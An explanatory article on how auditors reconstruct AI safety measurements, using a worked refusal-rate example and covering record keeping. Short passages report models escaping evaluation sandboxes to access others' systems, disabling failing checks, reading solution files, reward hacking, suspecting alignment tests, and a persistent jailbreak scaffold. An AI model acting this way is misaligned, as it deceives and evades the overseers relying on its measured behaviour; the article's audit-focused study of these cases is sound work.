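# How AI safety measurements are reconstructed for audit and how the evidence is kept

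## A reported safety figure and the people who check it

Auditors reconstruct an AI safety measurement by using retained evidence to establish how a developer or tester arrived at the number it reported. That number is often a simple percentage. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help making a poison or writing a phishing email. Forty calls fail and return no reply. The other 960 return replies, and a grader marks 30 of those as compliance, meaning that the model did what the request asked. The developer divides 30 by 960 and reports that its model complies with 3.1% of harmful requests.

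Anyone with the two counts can check the division. Checking whether 30 and 960 were the right counts is much harder, because each resulted from a series of choices that the percentage doesn't show. An external reviewer (an auditor, regulator or evaluator outside the organisation that produced the number) has to recover those choices from whatever the developer kept.

### The parts of an evaluation

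The 1,000 requests form the *task set*, the inputs that the developer gives the model. Its contents determine what the 3.1% measures. The same model will get a low figure on a set full of crude requests that any recent model refuses, and a higher one on a set of carefully disguised requests.

The requests go to a *checkpoint*, one exact saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers save many checkpoints, and one product name may cover several. If the test ran on a checkpoint from two weeks before release, the 3.1% may describe a model that no customer has used.

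The *scaffold* is the software around the checkpoint that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during a task. In a plain question-and-answer test, it may be little more than a standing instruction before each request, but an instruction to decline dangerous requests can by itself lower the compliance rate. *Sampling settings* also affect the rate. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and software draws from them, so the model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. The settings include the temperature (how strongly the draw favours the most likely continuations), the maximum length of a reply and the number of attempts at each request. The example has one attempt per request. If each request had five attempts and one compliant reply was enough to count as compliance, the developer would expect a higher figure from the same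 checkpoint.

Each attempt at a task produces a *transcript*, a full record of the inputs, replies, tool calls and tool results. A *grader* then scores the transcript. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for certain phrases, or a second language model working from written instructions. The reported figure depends a lot on how the grader scores borderline replies. If ten of the replies gave half of a dangerous recipe and then stopped, a stricter grader might have counted 40 compliant replies instead of 30, and the developer would have reported 4.2%.

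*Exclusions* are the attempts that the developer leaves out of the calculation, here the 40 failed calls. These calls produced no reply to grade, but excluding them still affects the reported rate. Had the developer kept them in the denominator, it would have reported 3.0%, and if the model would have complied with all 40, the rate over the full set would have been 70 in 1,000, or 7.0%. Where the true rate lies in that range depends on why the calls failed, which a reviewer needs the error log to determine. If they timed out, 3.1% would be too low, because a full answer to a harmful request will often run longer than a refusal, so timeouts would tend to remove compliant replies. If a filter in front of the model blocked the requests and returned an error, nothing harmful would have reached the user, and 3.0% is the better number for the product as a whole.

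The last step is *aggregation*, the calculation that turns individual scores into the reported figure. The developer pooled all the replies. Suppose that 60 of the 960 replies concerned weapons, and that the model complied in 12 of those and in 18 of the other 900. The rates are 20% and 2%. A developer that averaged the two rates would report 11% instead of about 3%, from the same transcripts and scores.

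### Who asks, and what they need to know

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish internal audits, which an organisation's own team conducts, from external ones. Outsiders rarely see internal audit results and tend not to find them credible. Their list of external auditors includes audit firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil society groups and government bodies, and these groups do not all want the same thing from a record.

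A regulator starts with a claim that a developer has filed or published and asks whether the test supports it for the product on the market. For the 3.1% figure, the regulator must therefore establish which checkpoint was tested before examining the task set and the exclusions. In the European Union, notified bodies do part of this work. They are independent organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems. As Verma and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act, these bodies examine the technical documentation and the developer's procedures for building the system.

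A hired auditor works under a contract and against agreed criteria. Besides the figure, the auditor has to know what procedure the developer committed to and whether staff followed it. This includes, for example, who approved the exclusion of the 40 calls and whether they had already seen the scores. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that customers need to learn from an assessment which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments and so benefits from demand for them, but the point about scope holds regardless.

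In AI, "evaluators" usually means technical groups that run their own tests. If an evaluator measures 6% where the developer reported 3.1%, it needs the developer's scaffold, sampling settings and grading instructions to find out whether the two numbers conflict. An incident investigator works backwards from a single event after something has gone wrong. If a customer obtained a working phishing kit from the model, the investigator wants to know whether the task set contained requests of that kind, and whether one of the 30 compliant replies had shown the weakness before release.

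Auditors and evaluators often depend on the developer for both payment and access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Bauer-Kahan reports hearing from evaluators who feel they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and that evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality. The second proposal depends on good records, which let a second reviewer check the first, though they do not remove the conflict of interest.

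### Measurements and single actions

To reconstruct a measurement, a reviewer has to account for the whole set of attempts and for the calculation over them. For a single action by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a mailbox), the reviewer asks which command the agent issued, with whose permissions, and what came back. The natural evidence for an action is an audit trail. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), which covers clinical trials, describes an audit trail as records that show each entry and each change, who made it, when and, where applicable, why. It says that in computer systems the trail should be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped.

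The measurement still often depends on the agent's actions. Suppose one of the 1,000 requests told an agent to send a phishing message from a test mailbox. In its closing reply, the agent claims to have sent the message, but the mail tool had returned an error. Whether this attempt belongs among the 30 depends on whether the developer's grading rule counts the intention or only a message that was sent. A reviewer can apply either rule only if the transcript includes the tool's result. If the developer kept only the closing replies, the reviewer cannot tell whether the count should be 30 or 29, and therefore whether the figure should be 3.1% or 3.0%.

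One attempt in 960 matters little, but agents leaving the test environment are a larger problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments. A score from such a run is suspect because the agent may have had help that the test's designers meant to keep out of reach. Someone has to go through the agent's actions one at a time to decide which scores to keep. An investigation of one agent depends less on the evidence for the overall score, because an investigator can often establish what that agent did without opening the other transcripts.

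### Where the idea of reconstruction comes from

Regulators of laboratory safety testing faced this problem in the 1970s. Drug and chemical manufacturers paid contract laboratories to test their products on animals and filed the results with US agencies. Thousands of tests at one contractor, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Illinois, were either fictitious or so poor that investigators could not determine how much of the work had been done. The laboratory had still delivered results in the form its contracts specified. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed rules for laboratory practice in 1976 and issued them in December 1978.

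Those rules, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), define raw data by their purpose. Raw data are worksheets, records, notes or exact copies of them that result from the original observations and activities of a study and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report of that study". They can be in any medium, including photographs, computer printouts and the output of automated instruments. A column in the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2016) says this was the first time "raw data" appeared as a regulated term, and criticizes some regulators for still not defining it.

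A parallel Environmental Protection Agency rule covers the step from data to conclusion. It requires a laboratory's final report to describe the "transformations, calculations, or operations performed on the data" and state where the laboratory will store the raw data, according to the text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If this rule applied to the invented figure, the developer would have to disclose that it removed the 40 failed calls and divided by 960, and state where the transcripts are kept.

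Clinical research adopted the same test. The 1996 international guideline on good clinical practice defined source data as information in original records, or certified copies of them, "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the trial". FDA guidance also uses the term "raw data" for both laboratory and clinical studies. The clinical definition no longer includes the word "reconstruction". In the current edition, the European Medicines Agency lists source records as original documents or data, with their metadata, or certified copies. The purpose remains under the heading "essential records", which together must allow someone to evaluate a trial's methods and conduct and so determine whether its results are reliable.

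By this standard, the 960 transcripts, the scores and the error log for the 40 failed calls are raw data, and a slide with the final percentage is not. The definition does not cover the checkpoint or the grader's instructions, because they are not observations. The laboratory rules cover their counterparts in separate sections, on the characterisation of the substance under test and the calibration of equipment. An AI developer that copied only the definition of raw data could keep every transcript and still be unable to show which model it had tested or how the grader had worked.

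AI also lacks the enforcement that laboratory rules have. Verma and colleagues report that AI documentation requirements, unlike those in healthcare, are neither clearly specified nor rigorously enforced. They also report that developers working on several fast-moving projects at once often treat documentation as optional.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until recently, few outsiders had any standing to ask a developer for what they needed to reconstruct its figures. That changed in 2026, when Illinois mandated audits and California set standards for the organisations that employ AI evaluators. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary document whose title uses the administration's preferred term for AI.

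The National Law Review describes four layers of control in the accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should verify that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty.

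The external auditor's task under the accord is to assess controls, not to verify published figures, but the two will be hard to separate in practice. A developer that wants to show its monitoring works will probably produce a rate, such as the share of planted attacks the monitor caught. The auditor then faces the same questions about exclusions and grading as with the 3.1%.

The signatories left open almost everything about how to answer them. According to the National Law Review, the text contains no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and no duty to publish the results. Kumari, in *US AI accord* (2026), notes that the companies are to work out standards and best practices in regular meetings. Desai concludes that two developers could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. None of the four layers, as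 these accounts describe them, includes a duty to keep the records an auditor would work from.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House made an announcement after a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. It said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on that schedule will have to check many figures from tests that developers ran months earlier, using whatever records the developers chose to keep.

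## Four ways to recreate a result

How far an auditor can check an old figure depends on what the developer kept. With the scores alone, the auditor can repeat the arithmetic. With the transcripts, the auditor can also regrade the replies, and with the model and its test setup, the auditor can rerun the whole test. If auditors write only that they "reproduced" the 3.1%, readers cannot tell which of these they did.

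### Tracing and recomputation

*Tracing* means following a reported figure back to the records behind it. For the 3.1%, the reviewer goes from the percentage to the counts of 30 and 960, then to a score file with one row per request, and then from each row to a transcript. For the 40 failed calls, the reviewer ends at the error log. The reviewer needs a record of which checkpoint the developer tested and identifiers that link the files, such as a request number that appears in every file.

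A reviewer who traces the 3.1% figure may find that the score file belongs to an older checkpoint, that some labels have no transcript, or that nobody recorded why the developer left out the 40 calls. The reviewer will not catch wrong labels, because tracing confirms only that a label exists and where it came from. Tracing also misses anything that was not used to calculate the figure, such as a worse run of the same 1,000 requests that the developer did not report.

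*Recomputation* means calculating the figure again from the stored scores. The reviewer needs all 1,000 rows, including the failed calls, plus the exclusion rule and the formula. These are enough to find a division error, duplicate rows, a denominator that doesn't match the stated exclusions, or an average of category rates where the developer promised a pooled rate. A fresh script is best because, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out, running the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that result may still be wrong. Even a fresh script relies on the stored scores, so if the grader marked every reply in French as a refusal, the reviewer will still get 3.1%.

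Financial auditors make a similar distinction. *AS 1105*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on evidence for audits of US public companies, separates recalculation (checking the arithmetic) from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff originally performed. In an AI evaluation, both the grading and the test itself are worth repeating, and the two kinds of repetition need separate names because they expose different errors.

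### Rescoring

*Rescoring* means grading the stored transcripts again and calculating the figure from the new scores. The reviewer needs complete transcripts and the grading instructions. In the running example, a second grader grades the 960 replies using the same written instructions, without seeing the first grader's labels. The second grader disagrees with 5 of the 30 compliance labels and 12 of the 930 others. The new count is 30 − 5 + 12 = 37, so the figure becomes 37/960, or 3.9%.

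The two graders agree on 943 of the 960 replies, or 98.2%. Because compliance is rare here, the 17 disagreements are still enough to raise the reported rate by almost a quarter, from 3.1% to 3.9%. The second grader may be wrong, so 3.9% is not necessarily the better figure. A third person could settle the 17 disputed replies. The rate would be 2.6% (25/960) if that person counted none of them as compliance and 4.4% (42/960) if they counted all of them.

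Rescoring only the 30 replies that the first grader marked as compliance would give a misleading result. The reviewer would find the five false alarms but miss the twelve overlooked cases, and would conclude that the developer had overstated the rate when it had in fact understated it. Adding a small random sample of the other 930 replies helps only a little. A sample of 100 would have about a one-in-four chance of including none of the twelve.

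When the grader is a fixed rule, rescoring can be almost exact. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which models rank experiments, some models saved their rankings in an unexpected layout. Two independently written programs recovered the rankings from the stored files, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹⁶.

Rescoring an agent can require more than reading its transcript, because some graders replay the agent's recorded tool calls in a rebuilt copy of the test environment and check the resulting state. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes how this failed in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The re-grading command identified one kind of recording by the agent's name. Four files had a closely related name that it didn't match, so the command rebuilt the environment without the user-side tools. Every replayed call to those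 tools returned "not found", but the command only issued warnings and kept grading. Separately, the paper reports that applying new grading criteria to four older files of airline tasks flipped 77 of 800 results, some in each direction. It concludes that re-grading is "itself a new measurement with its own errors".

A reviewer who rescores a result should keep the old scores next to the new ones. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this by default, although UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* also documents a mode that removes the old scores. UK AISI's *inspect score* documents separate options for using a new grader and for running a new calculation over the scores, so a reviewer can do each in a separate step.

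Rescoring can't fix errors that arose before grading. UK AISI reports fixing a bug in Inspect that changed logged inputs and outputs if an agent later edited a message. Anyone who rescored an affected log would have graded text that differed from what the model had received or written. Rescoring also can't fully correct for faulty task descriptions. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of a scientific coding benchmark, re-graded the models' original answers against corrected tests and reran most of the models on the corrected tasks. Re-grading alone accounted for only 20 to 35% of each model's gain on individual steps, and most of the improvement came from showing the models the corrected task descriptions.

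### Rerunning

In a *rerun*, the reviewer gives the same model the same tasks under the recorded conditions. This takes more material than the other three methods. The reviewer needs the checkpoint, the requests, the scaffold, the sampling settings, any tools and test environment, and the original grader, since a new grader might score the same answers differently. One missing setting can spoil the comparison. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI tests of hacking ability in simulated networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. A reviewer who didn't know the token budget could therefore get a very different score from the same checkpoint, even with everything else in hand.

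A rerun can expose a hidden instruction in the scaffold, an unrecorded setting, or a gap between the documented procedure and what staff did. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, adds that outside assessors may find errors in the original implementation just by following the documented steps, and may find that the model reacts strongly to small changes in wording that the first team never tried.

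A rerun does not reveal flaws it shares with the original run. For example, if most of the 1,000 requests are crude, the rerun will again give a figure near 3.1%. A model's replies also vary from run to run, so the reviewer should expect a somewhat different number even if the developer made no mistakes.

### Replication by a new method

Tracing, recomputation, rescoring and rerunning all examine one figure and how it was produced. An evaluator can also write 1,000 new requests, build another scaffold and measure compliance afresh. This is replication by a new method, and it tests the conclusion that the model seldom complies. It doesn't establish whether the developer calculated the original 3.1% correctly. The evaluator could measure 6% because the developer's task set was easier, or measure 3% and match, by luck, a figure the developer made up.

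The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction. In a *confirmatory* assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In a *robustness* assessment, they test the safety claim with methods the developer did not use, including attempts to break the safeguards. The four ways of recreating a figure are confirmatory, while replication by a new method is a form of robustness assessment.

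The Forum also counts some reviews that recreate nothing as confirmation. In a methodology review, assessors judge whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, for example whether a biology quiz measures the ability to build a weapon or only textbook knowledge. In a holistic review, they examine the reasoning from results to safety conclusions. The Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. An auditor could approve the test design behind the 3.1% figure without knowing whether the test was run properly.

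Terms for recreating a result are used inconsistently, so auditors should describe what they did. The Forum calls a rerun "replication testing". In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), replication means that a different team writes its own code, perhaps with different data. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) found that some researchers say "recomputation" and others "direct replication" for an attempt to repeat an experiment with its original data, code and analysis. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) lists one definition of reproducibility as the ability to recalculate a figure from data, and another that requires changes to the experiment.

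### Hard cases

When a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer rerun the test, but they can still trace, recompute and rescore from the files. The developer may have kept the checkpoint, so the reviewer should ask. Testing the successor model is not a rerun, so even if it also scored 3.1%, that would be no evidence about the old figure.

If a human grader has left the company, someone else can rescore the replies as long as the developer wrote down the grader's rule. Without a written rule, a second grader can still produce labels, but the reviewer cannot tell whether the 17 reversals are errors or the effect of a different rule. Tracking down the first grader might help a bit, but the PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence on their own, and a former employee's memory of 960 replies deserves no more trust.

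A task that used the live internet in March cannot be rerun exactly in October, because the web will have changed. If the transcripts include the pages that the agent received, the reviewer can rescore them as usual, and can also try feeding those pages back to the agent. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) treats a tool's response as part of the recorded context of a step, along with the random seed and the model version, and checks the repeated step against that same context. This works for one step at a time, but over a whole task the agent may enter a different search query, for which no page was recorded. Running the agent on the current web is a new measurement with the old method, and the reviewer should report it as one.

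If a provider changes a model but keeps its name, a rerun will seem to repeat the original test while actually testing a different model. The reviewer may then get a different result and wrongly accuse the developer of misreporting. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) gives examples of how much behaviour can differ under one name. Some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version on coarse statistics of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug in the serving software stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. The reviewer therefore has to know that the checkpoint and the serving software match those in the original test.

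Invented transcripts are even harder to detect. An employee who never ran the test could have another model write 960 plausible replies, 30 of them compliant, and file them as the test records. A reviewer could trace the reported figure to these records and recompute it exactly. Rescoring would find nothing wrong either, because a grader judges the text of a reply and not its origin. Financial audit has the same weakness. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, although they must do extra work if something suggests that a document is not genuine. A rerun would expose the invention if the true rate were 20%, but if it were about 3%, as the employee guessed, the rerun would appear to confirm a test that never took place.

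### Does an audit need a rerun?

People who would require a rerun can cite that last case. In tracing, recomputation and rescoring, the auditor works from files the developer supplied and so cannot establish where they came from. They can therefore argue that only a rerun tests whether the transcripts came from the stated model.

The point about the files is right, but a rerun is weak evidence of where they came from, as the lucky guess shows. Karvonen and colleagues offer a more direct check. When a model writes, common software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, adds them to the model's scores for the possible next tokens, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the weights, the settings and the seed can feed a stored transcript through the model once and recalculate those totals at each position. The verifier then measures the gap between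 the highest total and the stored token's total, which is zero if the stored token has the highest total. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. The method could detect a coarsely compressed copy of the model within 300 tokens. Text from an unrelated model should diverge far more, but the experiments tested wrong settings and compressed models, not forged transcripts. The check requires the weights, so outsiders cannot run it on a closed model without the developer's help. It is slower and easier to fool without the seed. A developer could also draw several genuine replies to each request, keep only the refusals, and still pass by supplying the seed for each refusal.

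Developers can also secure the evidence while the test runs. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields its contents even from the machine's operator. The hardware signs a statement that links digests of the model, the test code and the data to the result, so a later reviewer can check the signature instead of repeating the run. Their prototype handled only a compressed model with 8 billion parameters and cost about 22 times as much as ordinary GPU processing. The method also requires everyone involved to trust the hardware vendor, and it can't be applied to tests that have already been run.

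A better argument for reruns is that auditors see the model's behaviour for themselves. The PCAOB ranks evidence that an auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. However, the auditor sees the model only as it behaves on the day of the rerun, often on the developer's own servers. The rerun therefore supports a claim about the checkpoint's behaviour, but only indirectly supports a claim about last year's test.

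Cost is the most obvious objection to a full rerun. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would bear much of that cost, says that comprehensive reruns take substantial time and computing power and may require secrets that a company cannot safely share. A partial rerun reduces some of these problems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the second, "moderate" level, auditors reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit might cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the "limited" level below it, but the price also covers months of other work. They expect the moderate level to reveal negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud.

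The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors usually rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to find problems, but under PCAOB rules an auditor who hand-picks items cannot project the findings to the remaining items.

Another objection is that results vary between runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that an auditor's repeat of a computation may not match bit for bit even when the original was correct, so a mismatch proves little by itself. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* answers this by fixing a measure of distance and a tolerance in advance and accepting any repeat within that tolerance. This is reasonable, but a tolerance wide enough to accept honest reruns will also accept a figure that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount.

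A rule that every audit must include a rerun would make a figure impossible to audit if the checkpoint or the test websites are gone. It is reasonable to ask developers to keep these for future tests, but for old tests that have already lost them, the auditor can only make a narrower claim than a rerun would support.

An auditor needs to rerun the test to vouch for how the model behaves in it, but can vouch for how the figure was derived from the records without a rerun.

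| What the auditor wants to state | What the auditor has to do | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer holds records behind every count | Trace the figure | Labels, arithmetic, unreported runs |
| The 3.1% follows from the recorded scores | Recompute it | The labels |
| The stored replies yield about 3.1% under the written grading rule | Rescore them, refusals included | The origin of the replies |
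| The stated checkpoint complies at about this rate in this test | Rerun the test | The origin of the old replies, flaws in the task set |
| The stored replies came from the stated checkpoint | Check the tokens against the weights, or check a hardware signature made during the run | Selection among several runs |
| The model seldom complies with harmful requests | Replicate with new methods | The history of the 3.1% |

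Auditors who do rerun a test should first recompute and rescore the old results. Suppose the auditor reruns the 1,000 requests, has the second grader score the new replies and gets 4.5% instead of the original 3.1%. On its own, that gap could come from the model, the grading or the arithmetic. If the auditor already knows that the old scores recompute to 3.1% and that the second grader gives the old replies 3.9%, then the change of grader accounts for more than half of the gap, and the new run has to account only for the rise from 3.9% to 4.5%.

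## What the record of a measurement must contain

Auditors can check the 3.1% in these ways only if the developer kept the right records, most of which have to be made before or during the test. There are about a dozen steps between deciding what to test and publishing the number. Each step should add an item to the record, and a missing item usually leaves a question that nobody can answer later.

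Government bodies have begun to publish advice on what to keep. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators on automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out refusal tests like the one in the running example, but most of its advice on records applies to them just as well.

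### The claim and the protocol

The record starts with the claim the developer wanted to test and the decision that depended on it. Suppose the developer had decided to release its product only if it complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. If the record omits this, an auditor can't tell whether 3.1% was a pass, or whether the test measured the right thing. The input filter should be on if the claim is about the product, as customers will have it, and off if the claim is about the model alone.

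A claim about safeguards also depends on who the attacker is. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's testers used a coding agent to build a custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5. The scaffold inserted a reusable bypass into the conversation, kept it there from turn to turn, and obtained prohibited answers across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. If the developer's 1,000 requests were plainly worded, the 3.1% figure supports a claim about casual misuse but is very weak evidence about expert attackers.

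The *protocol* sets out how the developer will run the test: which tasks it will use, how the software will word and send them, how the grader will score the replies, and which attempts the developer may leave out. The auditor needs a version dated before the first scored run. If the protocol was written later, the auditor can't tell whether the developer set a rule in advance or chose it after seeing its effect. A developer could try three sets of grading instructions, get results of 5.6%, 4.4% and 3.1%, and write up the third as the plan.

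Some adjustment is legitimate, because a first attempt at a test often has unclear instructions or a broken format. The Network advises evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings they tried and dropped. It also advises them to make adjustments on one set of tasks and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported result.

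On a set of 1,000 requests, that would leave 200 to 300 for the final figure. The 3.1% covers all 1,000, so an auditor should ask which requests the developer saw while writing the system prompt. If staff kept rewording the prompt until the model refused these requests, the rate on new requests will probably be higher than 3.1%.

### The model and the test conditions

To identify the model, the record needs a *digest* of the checkpoint, a short value calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. A version label is weaker evidence because the developer can put new weights behind an old label. An outside evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can't calculate a digest, so the next best record is the version label, the company that served the model, and the date and time of each call. The developer can match these to a checkpoint later if it kept its deployment history.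 The Network asks for the provider's name because companies that serve the same model may give it a shorter context or store its weights at lower precision.

The record should contain the *system prompt* (the standing instruction before each request) and the safeguard settings alongside the digest. Without them, an auditor who reads a refusal can't tell whether the model declined on its own, followed an instruction to decline, or never received the request because a filter blocked it.

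The record needs the task set's version number as well as its file, since developers fix and replace tasks. Without the version number, an auditor may compare the 3.1% with last year's 4.5% and credit the model with an improvement that came from easier requests. The Network suggests numbering versions as programmers do, so that a reader can tell a redesign from a small fix. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, adds the date the tasks were written. Its example is a question about who the current prime minister of Canada is, since the right answer can change after an election. The date also matters for harmful requests, because instructions for exploiting a software flaw may become harmless once most users have installed the fix.

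Scaffold code changes often, so the record should give the exact state of the code, usually as a *commit hash* (the identifier that version-control software assigns to each saved state), plus the versions of any tools. Even one scaffold feature can affect results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier parts of a long session to keep the relevant details in view. When METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, expanded its tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it reported the change and tested models again under the new setup.

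The record should also describe the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which an agent works, and list what the agent could access from it. The Network lists ways in which models have gained high scores without doing the task, such as searching for the answers online, disabling the checks that their code had failed, and opening solution files left in the environment. If nobody recorded the permissions, an auditor can't tell which of these shortcuts were possible. For a plain question-and-answer test, the line "no tools, no network access" is enough.

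Sampling settings take up little space and are easy to forget. They include the level of reasoning effort for models that reason before answering. Suppose again that ten replies gave half of a dangerous recipe and then stopped. If the length limit was 300 tokens, the software probably cut them off, and the model would have given the other half to a customer with a higher limit. If the limit was 4,000 tokens, the model most likely stopped by itself. The replies look the same in both cases, so both the grader and the auditor need to know the length limit.

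### Transcripts and grades

The developer should keep every transcript, including those of failed calls and retries. Retries are the easiest to lose because many programs resend a call that times out and save only the reply that finally arrives. Suppose a model starts writing a long, harmful answer, the call times out, and the model refuses on the second attempt. The saved file shows only the refusal. If this happened often, the true compliance rate on first attempts could be well above 3.1%, and the saved transcripts would contain no sign of it.

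Transcripts also need labels that show what each run was for. The Network asks evaluators to mark whether a log belongs to a debugging run, a development run or the final test, and how the runs relate to one another. Otherwise an auditor who finds three sets of transcripts with rates of 2.4%, 3.1% and 5.2% has to take the developer's word for which set came from the final test.

If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developer should keep that text as well. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 a motive to underperform, since high scores might lead its developers to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. The answers alone would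 not have revealed this. A refusal test has the same weakness, because a model that recognises the test may refuse more often than it does with customers.

An auditor needs to know who or what graded the replies, which instructions the grader followed, and exactly what the grader returned. ISED asks evaluators to give the prompt and version of a grading model, or the written instructions for human graders. The Network asks them to keep the grading model's logs alongside those of the model under test. These logs can reveal errors that don't show in the labels alone. For example, a grading model might write "this is not compliance", and a script that searches for the word "compliance" might then record the reply as compliant. An auditor with the full output would spot the mistake in minutes, but one with only the labels would have to regrade the replies to discover that something was wrong,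 and still wouldn't know why.

ISED also warns that a model used to count refusals may misclassify them systematically, and asks evaluators to say how far people checked its work. An auditor can do little with a statement that staff "spot-checked" the grades, but can use a list of the replies they checked, with the human label for each, to calculate how often the model was wrong and in which direction.

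### The exclusion rule and the calculation

Much can depend on one rule, as the 40 failed calls show. Suppose the error log has a code for each call, and that 12 calls timed out and the filter blocked the other 28.

| How the developer treats the failed calls | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 40 | 30 / 960 | 3.1% |
| Count all 40 as safe | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Count all 40 as unsafe | 70 / 1,000 | 7.0% |
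| Count the 28 blocked calls as safe, leave out the 12 timeouts | 30 / 988 | 3.0% |
| Count the 28 blocked calls as safe and the 12 timeouts as unsafe | 42 / 1,000 | 4.2% |

With a release limit of 5%, the rule for counting failed calls determines whether the developer may release the product. If the developer had recorded only that 40 calls failed, an auditor could not rule out 7.0% and so could not confirm the decision. With the error codes, the auditor can count the blocked requests as safe and assume the worst about the timeouts. That gives 4.2%, which is under the limit, so the auditor can confirm the decision without a rerun.

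This works only because the claim is about the product. If the claim were about the model alone, the 28 blocked requests would be attempts that the model never received, and the highest possible rate would go back to 7.0%.

Disqualifying runs can change a result substantially. OpenAI cites METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a chosen rate. The estimate was about 13 hours until human reviewers found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. Once METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Deciding what counts as a hack takes judgement, so an auditor needs the list of disqualified runs and the reason for each one. OpenAI likewise recommends that reports show which successes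 the evaluators disqualified and why.

The record should include the code for the final calculation and the score file it read. A description such as "average compliance rate" can fit several calculations. Suppose a test makes five attempts at each request, and the model complies with one of the requests only once. That request scores 1 if any compliant reply is enough, 0 if the majority decides, and 0.2 if the developer takes the average. Without the code to show which rule the developer applied, an auditor has to try each one and hope that only one gives the published figure.

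### Decisions, and notes made at the time

Software doesn't normally record why someone approved an exclusion or released a product despite a failed test. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design that puts such decisions into the same dated sequence as the technical events. Training and evaluation software adds an entry when it saves a checkpoint or finishes an evaluation, with the code version, the dataset version and the results. Staff add three kinds of entry by hand: approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations (statements that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete). Each manual entry records who made the decision, why, what it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

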